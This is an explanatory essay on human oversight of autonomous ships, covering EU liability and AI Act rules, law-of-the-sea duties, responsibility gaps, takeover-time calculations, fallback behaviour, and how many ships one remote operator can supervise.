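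The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will give injured people an easier route to compensation and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date set by a correction published in May 2026. Navigation systems already at sea, such as Yara Birkeland's, therefore remain under the 1985 directive, at least until they are substantially modified.

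Under the new directive, the claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, and has to presume a defect if the maker refuses. It also has to presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could decide a case about a neural network that failed to recognise a tanker, although the maker can rebut the presumption.

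The directive protects only natural persons, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A sailor burned on the tanker could claim, and so could the owner of a damaged private yacht, but the company that owns the tanker could not claim for the ship. The largest losses in a collision like the Solong's would therefore still fall under the 1910 and 1976 conventions and ordinary negligence law.

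Under Article 13, a maker's liability to an injured person is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Having a human on the loop therefore does not protect the software maker, at least against this kind of claim. The maker of the software that missed the tanker could not pay the burned sailor less by arguing that the operator should have pressed the override. It could only try to recover part of the money from the operator's employer afterwards.

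A shipowner that writes software for its own use counts as the software's manufacturer under the directive. The directive forbids national law to limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but the 1976 convention lets shipowners limit theirs. Which rule prevails for a company that is both is unsettled. The right to compensation from a manufacturer generally expires after ten years, and cargo ships often sail for 25, so manufacturers may not be liable for harm that occurs late in a ship's life.

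### The EU AI Act at sea

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. It does not apply directly to marine equipment, although it seems well suited to a ship's navigation system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the Marine Equipment Directive in Section B. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few provisions apply to high-risk systems in that section, and article 14 is not among them.

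The AI Act can affect human oversight of ships indirectly. Under the amendment in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 105*, the European Commission has to "take into account" the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under article 14, when it sets technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. The Commission does not have to copy article 14, so how much oversight a ship needs will depend on those standards.

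The amendment covers only AI that is a safety component, a term the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed in July. A system now qualifies only if its intended purpose, as defined by its provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Collision avoidance should qualify. Software that only saves fuel or adds convenience does not, so a supplier has some reason to describe a borderline product as a route optimiser. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, the high-risk rules for products start on 2 August 2028. The Commission therefore has less than two years if it wants marine standards ready by then.

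### Responsibility gaps and capability gaps

Courts can usually use these laws to make somebody pay, but that does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control how it will behave. If software learns from experience, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict what it will do, so it can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

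On ships, the responsibility gap is probably narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. The software that chooses a manoeuvre often follows explicit rules, and a flag state can require that it approve any updates. The software that recognises other vessels is the weak point, because a neural network that has passed thousands of tests may still miss an anchored tanker against a low sun, and its engineers may be unable to explain why afterwards. If they tested it properly and the operator had no warning, there is a real gap because nobody is to blame. A legislature can still make the owner pay for the harm, but that would not make anyone guilty of causing it.

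Meaningful human control is the usual answer. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it and to relevant facts about its surroundings. A ship that keeps to its schedule by passing a few metres from a kayak fails this condition, even if an operator watched throughout. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for the consequences.

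Neither condition requires a person to approve each turn. A certified system with a well-informed engineer behind it could meet both, while a ship whose operator approves every proposal without understanding it could fail. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) takes the stricter view that every ethically weighty decision should involve a person with enough expertise to judge it.

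The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame will fall on the wrong person, rather than on no one. She argues that the human nearest an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely controlled and so protecting the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case fits Elish's argument only partly, because the driver had been streaming a television programme, but the company had given one person a monitoring job that few people do well for hours.

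Motin had the radar, the steering, the alarm and more than half an hour to act, and he used none of them, so he was not a crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure he had little control over. But the outcome shows how the law distributes the burden, since the man on watch went to prison while the owners' liability was capped. A remote operator could bear the same share of the blame with far less control.

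Leite Neves da Luz argues that the danger described as a responsibility gap is more precisely a capability gap. The law already makes someone responsible, but that person may lack the information, time, authority or means of intervention that the duty requires. The master has to understand what the system is doing and why, have enough time to act, and know who is in charge among the master, the operators and the company. After an incident, an investigator must be able to establish whether intervention was realistically possible.

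This idea is more useful for ships because people can test for it before anyone is hurt. Suppose the operator of the uncrewed Solong gets an alarm two minutes before impact, while dealing with an engine fault on another ship. The log shows a named operator, a working override and no intervention. It should also show that the operator needed three minutes to understand the situation. Leite Neves da Luz wants the code's experience-building phase to deliberately create such situations, with competing alerts from several ships, degraded links and overrides under time pressure. Failed interventions in these tests would be more informative than many uneventful voyages.

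### Duties under the law of the sea

Article 94 of UNCLOS requires each state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships flying its flag, and to ensure that each has a properly qualified master and officers. Leite Neves da Luz reads the convention as allowing a master to command from ashore if the arrangement produces qualified and effective control. Following the MASS Code helps a flag state show that it meets this condition, but the code is voluntary, so it does not yet count as one of the generally accepted international regulations article 94 refers to.

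Distance makes the duty harder to carry out. If a ship flies the Liberian flag and its master works from an office in Norway, Liberia can't send officers into that office without Norway's consent. Its best means of oversight is the certificate that the code calls for at each remote operations centre. A flag state that issues the certificate on paperwork alone, without watching the operators work, would have a weak claim to effective control.

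Under Article 98, the flag state must also require the master to assist anyone found in danger of being lost at sea, to go to the rescue of people in distress as fast as possible where that can reasonably be expected, and to assist the other ship and its crew after a collision. Moving the master ashore does not remove the duty. The code calls for ship-specific rescue plans and equipment that works without a crew on board.

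An uncrewed Solong could have stayed near the burning tanker, relayed radio messages and released life rafts, but it could not have lifted an unconscious sailor out of the water without special equipment. A remote operations centre can easily receive a radio distress call, but to notice a swimmer without a radio it depends on cameras and software trained mostly to find ships. A master need not help if doing so would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. A ship with no crew or passengers has fewer reasons to stay away, so in this respect more may be expected of it. Leite Neves da Luz points out that if a ship can't help because nobody designed it to, the capability gap becomes a breach of the law of the sea.

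### Whether a proven system still needs a human

In an earlier version of their paper, Albrecht and colleagues ask whether a human operator must be brought back if an autonomous system demonstrably meets its safety requirements. They make a strong case that this isn't necessary. Companies remove people from a task to gain speed, accuracy or safety. If a person then has to check every decision properly, the system slows to that person's pace, and checks fast enough to avoid this are too cursory to be meaningful.

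Britain's accident investigators give the objection some support. They concluded in their 2025 annual report that "humans do not make good monitors", as quoted in Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025), the investigators also questioned whether advancing technology would serve the watchkeeper's role better. A system that only kept looking ahead would have done better than Motin on the morning of the collision.

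One reply is that people can be much better monitors than this if the job is designed well. In Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren argues that control takes real authority, situational awareness, time and the ability to intervene, not just "a symbolic emergency button". Better displays and training would help, but Sætren's co-author Stig Ole Johnsen concedes that operators have to step in precisely when they are least engaged. Good design reduces that problem, but nobody has shown that it eliminates it on a long, quiet watch.

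A better reply is that no large autonomous ship has yet been shown to be at least as safe as a crewed one. Suppose that crewed ships on some route have one serious collision per 100 ship-years. To be 95% confident that an autonomous system does at least as well, its owner would need about 300 ship-years without a serious collision. Three ships would take a century to produce that record, and a major software update could make the earlier years irrelevant. Simulations and near misses can reduce the time needed, but only if they reproduce the rare situations in which the software fails. The evidence would also apply only inside the operational envelope, and somebody has to decide what to do when the ship leaves it.

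If the evidence does arrive, the objection should prevail on the continuous watch. Albrecht and colleagues accept that other forms of governance can take over where the risk is demonstrably low and there are no special ethical concerns, and few autonomous systems are less like a weapon than a ship moving containers along a quiet coast. Somebody would still have to answer for the ship, but an accountable manager who approved the system and an owner who pays without proof of fault could do so without watching it continuously. A rescue, or a decision to leave the operational envelope, would still need a person on call. The MASS Code does not yet allow quite this much, because it requires every ship to have a master with the means to intervene, however good its software's record.

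## Taking over in time

A master with the means to intervene can prevent a collision only if there is enough time to use them. The MASS Code specifies "ample time" without giving a number, but an engineer can estimate one for a particular ship and situation by adding up the time each step takes, from detecting the danger to steering clear of it.

Takeover time starts when the ship's sensors detect the danger. The software needs some seconds to confirm that the object is real and to raise an alert. The alert and the camera pictures then cross the data link, with some delay. The operator has to reach the controls, which can mean turning away from another ship's screens or, on a ship with a small crew, getting out of a bunk and climbing to the bridge. The operator then has to gain situational awareness by working out what the other vessel is, where it is heading, what the software is already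 doing, and whether a turn would put the ship in the way of something else. Then the operator decides what to do, and the order travels back over the link.

The ship also takes time to respond to a command. A loaded cargo ship carries on almost straight for a while after the rudder moves, and it takes much longer to stop than to turn. The last safe manoeuvre is the latest point at which a turn or a change of speed still keeps the ship clear. An intervention works only if all the steps leading up to the manoeuvre are finished before that point.

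### Response time and deadline

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, reduce the problem to two quantities. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator could take to get to the controls, understand what is happening and be prepared to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. Both apply to one particular operational scenario. The operator can safely be away from the controls if

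T_DL > T_MR

Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough values for T_MR of 20 minutes if the crew is asleep and one minute if the operator is awake but busy with another task.

The condition uses "longest" and "shortest" so that it covers the slowest operator facing the earliest deadline. If an owner used the average response time instead, and the average operator only just took over in time, about half of the takeovers would come too late.

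The software also has to calculate its deadline, T_DL. If it can't, the operator has to stay near the controls and judge how long it is safe to look away, much as a watch officer does with an ordinary autopilot. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, later described T_DL as how far ahead the system can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. They point out that the system therefore has to raise the alert before it reaches its limits. If the software can't handle a fishing fleet and the operator needs a minute to take over, the alert has to come at least a minute before the ship reaches the fleet. The operator can therefore look away in fewer conditions than the software can handle.

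This works well for handovers but not for takeovers. Suppose the software has mistaken an anchored tanker for part of the coastline. It will calculate a deadline that appears to leave the operator plenty of time, and the condition will seem to hold until the collision. An inspector could test T_MR by calling operators without warning and timing their responses, but an error in T_DL is much harder to find because the software that makes the mistake also calculates T_DL.

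A person taking over a ship has a better chance of understanding the situation in time than one taking over a car, because most merchant ships move slowly and have room to manoeuvre. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, argue that leaving the hardest situations to a person simplifies the automation, and that this may be why autonomous ships are more likely than autonomous cars in mixed traffic. Their argument depends on the person having enough time to take over.

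### Two ships meeting head-on

Suppose an autonomous cargo ship and another ship approach each other head-on at 12 knots each. They close at 24 knots, or about 12.3 metres a second, so they would cover a gap of two nautical miles in 300 seconds. The collision regulations require both ships to turn to starboard, but an operator can't assume the other ship will, and in this example it holds its course.

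The step times below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic. A mid-sized cargo ship takes 120 seconds to move a few hundred metres sideways, while a small, agile USV takes 20 seconds to get clear. Reaching the controls takes 10 seconds and understanding the situation takes 40, which together is slightly less than the minute that Rødseth and colleagues allow for someone busy with another task.

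| Seconds | Cargo ship, detection at 2 miles | Cargo ship, detection at half a mile | Small USV, detection at half a mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision at detection | 300 | 75 | 75 |
| The vessel's own response | 120 | 120 | 20 |
| **Left before the last safe turn** | **180** | **−45** | **55** |
| Confirming the object and raising the alert | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Data link, both directions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
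| Reaching the controls | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Building situational awareness | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Deciding and entering the order | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| **Margin** | **100** | **−125** | **−25** |

With detection at two miles, the operator has 100 seconds to spare. That margin falls to zero if detection happens at about 1.3 miles, and every ten seconds of extra delay increases this minimum distance by about 120 metres.

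The software detected nothing until half a mile, 45 seconds after the cargo ship's last chance to turn safely. Neither a faster operator nor software that turned immediately would have prevented the collision, although a late turn might have made it less severe. Preventing it would have required earlier detection or a slower approach.

The small USV still has time to avoid the object, but the operator's order arrives 25 seconds too late. If the software turns by itself once it has confirmed the object, it has 45 seconds to spare. For late detections like this one, requiring a person to approve the turn causes a collision that the software could have avoided.

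The 100-second margin at two miles also depends on the software raising an alert. If the software misses the other ship and the operator looks at each ship's screen once every two minutes, the wait for the next look could use up the whole margin.

### How long people take

Good measurements of takeovers at sea are scarce. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers will take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. That figure is best read as a minimum, because studies with values of around 20 seconds or more assume that the person is already in the control room (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*). Takeovers in a realistic scenario with traffic, bad visibility and a second alarm should take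 longer.

Rødseth and Wennersberg think it "very likely" that an operator ashore needs less than a minute to take over safely after an alert. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, based on car experiments, which indicate that seven seconds may be enough, and on a control room design in which each operator is responsible for at most six ships and colleagues take over the more complex incidents.

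Studies of car drivers are a weak basis for estimating how quickly a remote operator can take over a ship. In one driving-simulator experiment with 60 people, 90 percent of heavily distracted drivers had switched off the automation within seven or eight seconds. But drivers can switch it off before they understand the traffic around them. A driver can also see the road by looking up, while a remote operator may first have to find the right camera.

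Drivers who have more time to take over from an automated car generally do so more slowly but better, according to a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues cited in Liang's (2025) review of research on car takeovers. A test with a short deadline, such as the windows of 20 or 60 seconds in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, can therefore produce faster but worse takeovers than people would make with more time. Anyone setting T_MR from such tests should consider the quality of the takeovers as well as their speed.

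Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, asks whether operators need "six seconds or six minutes" to take over. An officer on the bridge who has been following the situation might be ready in seconds, but Porathe expects an operator who has been busy with another vessel to need minutes. In the head-on example, the operator has at most 150 seconds to reach the controls and understand the situation. Rødseth and Wennersberg's figure of one minute is within that limit, but three minutes would be too long. Until someone measures how long operators with several ships take, Porathe's expectation seems the safer one to use for them.

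The best evidence on takeovers that take minutes rather than seconds comes from captains. Wróbel and colleagues treated an ordinary ship as a kind of autonomous system because, from the captain's point of view, it runs by itself until the watch officer calls for help. The captain then has to take over with little idea of what is wrong. Of the 47 master mariners they surveyed online, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers.

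The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes. The correlation between experience and speed was practically zero. For their most recent call, the captains reported taking 3.2 of the 10.3 minutes available, and for their most stressful call, 3.1 of 8.1 minutes.

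On average, then, a captain had about five minutes left to act even in the most stressful cases. This is reassuring, but an average doesn't show the worst cases, which matter for safety. Nine of the 47 captains gave five minutes as their emergency response time, during which a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. If the cargo ship in the head-on example called its captain from elsewhere on board, an average response of 2.9 minutes would make the turn about 20 seconds too late. For the slowest captain, who gave ten minutes, the software would have to detect the other ship five miles away.

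These times are the captains' recollections, and Wróbel and colleagues say that the sample can hardly be called representative. The figures also transfer imperfectly to a remote operator, who is probably already sitting near the controls. But the captains had an officer on the bridge who could explain what was happening. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 respondents rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective. An operator taking over from software has only the alarms and displays, at least at first, and may spend some of the time saved by not climbing to the bridge on working out the problem.

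A sleeping crew needs the most warning. Rødseth and Wennersberg suggest that a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. With the other assumptions unchanged, the ship in the head-on example would have to detect the other vessel about nine miles away. Radar usually picks up a large ship at that distance but may miss a small fibreglass yacht, so leaving the bridge empty at night would be risky even though the yacht approaches more slowly.

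### When the time runs out

The software needs a safe fallback if nobody takes over in time. Porathe's rule in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* is that the system must always have a plan and should not ask people for split-second decisions. The system starts carrying out its preferred action and invites the operator to overrule it. An alarm screen counts down to when the software will act. Porathe also proposes "operator readiness levels", which indicate how quickly the operator can be expected to answer, so that the software calls earlier when the operator is watching many ships than when watching one.

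Letting the software act first saves time if its decision is right. If the decision is wrong, the operator has to stop a turn that has already begun, and the ship needs time to stop swinging before it can turn the other way. The operator may therefore have less time to correct a bad turn than to order a good one. An early, moderate course change leaves more room for correction than a hard turn at the last moment, as long as it is large enough for the other ship to notice.

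Rødseth and Wennersberg say that if a ship has to enter a fallback state, the risk in that state must be tolerable but need not be the lowest possible. This standard is practical because the least risky action depends on the circumstances, so a fallback state that designers choose in advance can't always be the best one.

Slowing down is usually the mildest choice. It gives the operator more time, but the gain is limited because the other ship keeps coming. If the cargo ship in the example could drop instantly from 12 knots to 6, the ships would take 400 seconds to close the two miles between them instead of 300. In reality it would slow gradually and gain less time. Its rudder would also become less effective as it slowed.

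Holding position requires thrusters that can push against wind and current from any direction. Survey vessels and ferries often have them, but an ordinary cargo ship with one propeller and a rudder will drift when it stops. Anchoring requires shallow enough water, a seabed that holds the anchor, and no cables or pipelines underneath. A designer who writes "stop and anchor" into the fallback plan has to check these conditions along the whole route.

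Stopping can also cause a collision. In a crossing encounter, the ship that doesn't have to give way must keep its course and speed. If a crewed ship turns to pass behind an autonomous tanker, and the tanker then loses its data link and stops, the tanker will end up in the crewed ship's path. In a busy shipping lane, the ships behind must also avoid the tanker, which can hardly steer out of their way once it has stopped.

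An automatic shutdown can endanger a ship in bad weather, as happened to the cruise ship Viking Sky on 23 March 2019. It was sailing along the Norwegian coast in a storm with 1,373 passengers and crew. According to Porathe, who worked from an interim investigation report and press coverage, the engine automation responded to low lubricating oil by shutting down the diesel generators, apparently without human approval. Shutting down protects an engine from damage, but the generators also powered the propellers, and the ship drifted towards the rocks with both anchors down. At the worst point it was about ten minutes and one ship's length from running aground. The crew restarted the generators after about half an hour.

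The designers had chosen shutdown as the safe state for each engine, but it put the ship in great danger. Sheltered water was only half an hour away, and Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to delay the shutdown and risk the engines. An uncrewed ship would need that option even more, since it would have no engineers on board to restart the engines.

### When the link fails

If the link fails, T_MR is infinite, because even an alert operator can't take over. The condition then holds only if the ship can keep itself safe until the link comes back.

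MUNIN, an early European project on uncrewed ships in which Porathe took part, planned for the ship to stop whenever it lost contact with the shore. In the earlier of the two papers, Porathe considers this too crude. In the middle of an ocean, with no other ship within 30 nautical miles, the ship might as well continue on its course for some time and wait for the link to return. In a crowded lane in the English Channel, it should first check for ships coming up from behind on its starboard side, then leave the lane, and only then hold position or anchor. Meanwhile it should broadcast recorded messages on the radio and show the proper signals. This is much better than stopping on the spot, but it requires the software to make several correct decisions in heavy traffic while nobody ashore can correct it.

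The designer must also choose how long an outage can last before the ship reacts. A ship that entered its fallback state after every two-second dropout would be a nuisance to everyone around it. In the head-on example, an outage that begins with the alert can last up to 100 seconds before the operator's order arrives too late. The margin is smaller near a harbour and the ship should react sooner there, so a fixed timeout for the whole voyage will be too cautious in some places and too slow in others.

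For short outages, Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's navigation software ashore, fed with the same data. If the link drops, the copy keeps predicting what the ship is doing, and the operator can follow the simulation for a while. This might save the operator some seconds in getting reoriented when the link returns. But the simulation would not include a yacht that appeared after the link failed, and Porathe acknowledges that it would soon be out of date. The idea was still a concept and had not been tested on users.

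An outage is also likely to coincide with other problems, since a fire that the operator needs to see may burn through the antenna cable. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson studied such a combination in an exercise on an uncrewed river passenger ferry. Professional rescue services, with a simulated remote operator and simulated passengers, dealt with a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a loss of contact with the shore. Observations and interviews revealed problems with coordination, communication, situational awareness and physical access to the ferry. When the link is down, rescuers need a way to stop and board the ferry without the operator's help.

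### A model that buys time

Ordinary collision avoidance software works mainly with positions and speeds. It can steer around a buoy, but it doesn't interpret the blue and white flag on it, which means divers are in the water. Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model, an AI model that produces text from images and text, could choose a cautious manoeuvre for the ship to follow in such cases until a person takes over.

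When an alert comes in, software separate from the vision-language model marks the water in a camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of the shore and visible obstacles. The model receives the image with the paths numbered and picks one, or picks zero to hold position, with a few words of explanation. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot. If the model gives no answer or an invalid one, the vessel holds position. The operator can override the system with a joystick at any time, and the overall voyage plan stays unchanged.

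The joystick takes effect immediately, but not at full strength. At first the software's command has full weight and the operator's has half. The weights then shift over a set transition period until only the operator's command counts. Under the published formula, if the two commands are equal and opposite, the boat follows the software for the first third of the transition. This hardly matters with a short transition on a small boat, but on a larger ship a flag state would want to compare it with the code's requirement for an immediate override.

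Christensen and colleagues first tested the models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The best-scoring model reached 0.87 out of 1 for recognising the danger, explaining it and suggesting a sensible response, but needed about 59 seconds. Two faster settings scored 0.83 in about six and seven seconds. Taking some 50 seconds longer raised the score by only 0.04, and that delay matters when time to respond is limited.

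Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the options for each scene. The best model, choosing by majority vote over three tries, picked an option that the raters' consensus accepted in 68 percent of scenes. Always taking the path furthest to starboard achieved 50 percent, and always holding position achieved 45 percent. The model seems better than these simple rules, but with only 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap.

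In simulations of the fire scenes, the model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Holding position left the distance unchanged, and keeping course brought the vessel 4.3 metres closer. At one knot, the vessel could not travel far in a minute.

The models did worst on diver flags and people in the water, which were small in the picture and easy to confuse with buoys. Those were the only two categories with unedited photographs. The researchers had used AI to insert the fires and signs into real images, so the high scores there may be partly due to the editing. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably be faster and more accurate, but they still couldn't react without an alert.

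A separate monitor is supposed to raise that alert by comparing each camera image with a set of ordinary scenes. In a small test, it caught all ten artificial anomalies and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of 100 ordinary images. It checks an image every one or two seconds, so if its errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds on average. The real rate could be quite different because successive images look much alike. An operator who gets many false alarms will take longer to believe a real one.

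The researchers then did five live runs on a five-metre research vessel in a Norwegian harbour, placing a diver flag on a buoy and raising the alert by hand. The chain worked from alert to manoeuvre to human override, but the model they had chosen took about 30 seconds to respond. An operator who needs only a little more than 20 seconds to take over would already be in control by then. The method gains time only if the model is faster than the person, so the six-second models are more promising. The researchers also assumed that the vessel starts from rest, so the study doesn't show what a ship already moving at 12 knots should do while it waits for an answer.

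The same runs also tested the handover with five people, three of whom had never driven a boat. All five recognised the problem at least partly, took over safely and brought the vessel to the nearest dock. But they had practised with the controls beforehand, and the researchers led them to the desk only after the software had begun its manoeuvre. The trial left out noticing the alarm and reaching the controls, and it produced no takeover times.

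Its most useful finding is that operators had problems even after they had sat down. Several participants couldn't tell whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. They found the explanation too long to read during a manoeuvre, and they missed information on the map while watching the camera picture. If an operator has 40 seconds to understand the situation, spending ten of them working out whether the software is steering leaves too little time for everything else.

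## How many ships one person can supervise

So far, the operator who takes over has dropped everything else to handle one ship, but owners want each operator to watch several. In Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, SINTEF researcher Håvard Nordahl says ships need to become more independent so that one crew can oversee more than one.

The number of ships per operator determines both the cost of oversight and how much attention each ship gets. Staffing one desk day and night takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, whether the desk covers one ship or six. With three ships, that is 1.4 people per ship, and each ship gets at most 20 minutes of attention an hour. Six ships would halve those figures to 0.7 people and ten minutes.

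The staffing saving shrinks quickly as an operator supervises more ships. Going from one ship to three saves 2.8 people per ship, but going from three to six saves only another 0.7, while the operator's work grows with every ship. An owner therefore gets most of the benefit from the first two extra ships.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have studied the same problem for more than 20 years. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that name for the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two averages. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, IT, is how long a person then needs to bring it back to its best. For ships, the formula is

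ships per operator = NT / IT + 1

The division gives the number of other ships the operator can deal with while the first one runs alone, and the "plus one" is the first ship. If a ship can run alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the operator has time for six others during those 30 minutes, so one person could supervise seven ships.

When the ships differ, Crandall and colleagues check whether each can run alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose one of the seven ships enters a harbour approach, where it can run alone for only ten minutes. The operator can attend to two other ships in that time, so has to pass the remaining four to somebody else. A ratio of ships to operators that is safe in open water can therefore become unsafe within minutes, even if the operator and the software stay the same.

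Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound, and at seven ships the operator in the example would work without a break. The bound is also calculated from averages. A ship that can run alone for 30 minutes on average will sometimes need help after five, so the response deadline in the takeover condition uses the shortest time instead.

One person can supervise even fewer ships if the ships have to wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated drones that had to wait while the operator got reoriented, dealt with another drone or failed to notice that one needed help. Including these delays cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because the operator lost situational awareness. Even when the operator handled only exceptions, capacity fell by 36 percent. If the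 same reductions applied to the seven ships, one person could supervise between two and four.

The number of ships one person can supervise also depends on how long the operator trusts each ship to run alone. According to *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common formulas both overestimated capacity, and they overestimated it by more when the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability was larger. If a ship can manage alone for 30 minutes, an operator who trusts it for only ten will return too early each time and have time for three ships, while one who trusts it for an hour will return half an hour late.

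### When two ships need help at once

The formula works only if no two ships need attention at the same time. In the example, each ship needs attention for five minutes in every 35, or one-seventh of the time. If these needs arise independently among seven ships, the chance that none needs attention at a given moment is (6/7)⁷, or 34 percent, and the chance that exactly one does is 40 percent. Two or more ships therefore need the same person 26 percent of the time.

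| Ships per operator | Share of the operator's time in demand | Two or more ships need attention at once | A ship that calls finds another already in need | Desk staff per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 29% | 2% | 14% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 43% | 6% | 27% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 57% | 10% | 37% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 86% | 21% | 54% | 0.7 |
| 7 | 100% | 26% | 60% | 0.6 |

For safety, the fourth column matters more than the third. With three ships, two or more need help only 6 percent of the time, but when a ship calls for help, there is a 27 percent chance that another already needs it. If the operator finishes that five-minute job first, the second ship waits two and a half minutes on average, longer than the 100 seconds the operator had to spare in the head-on example. The operator could interrupt the first job, but would have to decide which ship can wait before knowing what is wrong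 with the second.

False alarms also take up the operator's time. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026), a study for the technology company ABB, draws on visits to Nordic ferries and shore centres and on input from 44 maritime professionals. Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that almost half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. If each ship produced two false alarms an hour, an operator supervising six ships would get one every five minutes on average.

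It is also optimistic to assume that ships need attention independently of each other. Marit and Therese cross the same fjord, so they will often be in the same fog. Suppose fog raises the share of time each ship needs attention from one-seventh to half. Two or more ships would then need the operator at once 50 percent of the time in a group of three, and 94 percent of the time in a group of seven. Port schedules have a similar effect, because ships that arrive for the same tide or the start of the same working day reach their most demanding stage together.

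A fault at the remote operations centre can affect every ship at the same time. A failed network switch or a bad software update could trigger alerts from all seven ships together, or cut off contact with them all. Man and Persson saw a connection fail during one of their visits. On another hybrid ferry, engineers described blackouts that set off hundreds of alarms on a single ship.

The usual remedy is to have a second person step in. At one centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator takes over the rest of the fleet when a colleague is busy with a critical event. The people they spoke to thought this arrangement could become fragile with more ships. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely operated road vehicles, quotes Hashimoto and colleagues on how many extra operators are needed when one vehicle in a group of N requires a takeover. They put the upper limit at N−1,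 one for every other vehicle.

A backup operator works well when one ship has an engine fault. But when fog covers a whole coast, the other operators are busy too, and a fault at the centre can disable both the operator's desk and the backup's. Counting the backup also lowers the number of ships per person. If three operators each watch three ships and a fourth stands by, the centre has 2.25 ships per person rather than three.

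### Experiments with one, three and six ships

The broadest experiment on ships is *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, by Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024). Thirty-two people supervised simulated ships and had to intervene twice, first in a handover and then in a takeover. The researchers varied five factors:

- whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer
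- whether the participant monitored passively for five or 30 minutes
- whether the participant supervised one ship or three
- whether the time available to act was 20 or 60 seconds
- whether a decision support system was available

Participants did worse when they supervised three ships instead of one, when they had less time, and when they had no decision support. Navigators and gamers both had useful skills, but neither group did better overall. The longer monitoring period affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

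Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, and there were only 32 participants. A comparison of one ship with three can still include all of them, with roughly 16 in each group if the groups were equal. But any finding about a particular combination, such as gamers with three ships, rests on very few people. In a 2023 version of the paper, the researchers reported that gamers had an advantage when the number of ships and decision support were also taken into account, and that monitoring time mattered in combination with time pressure. The 2024 version emphasizes both findings much less. The result for three ships appears in both versions and is much more reliable.

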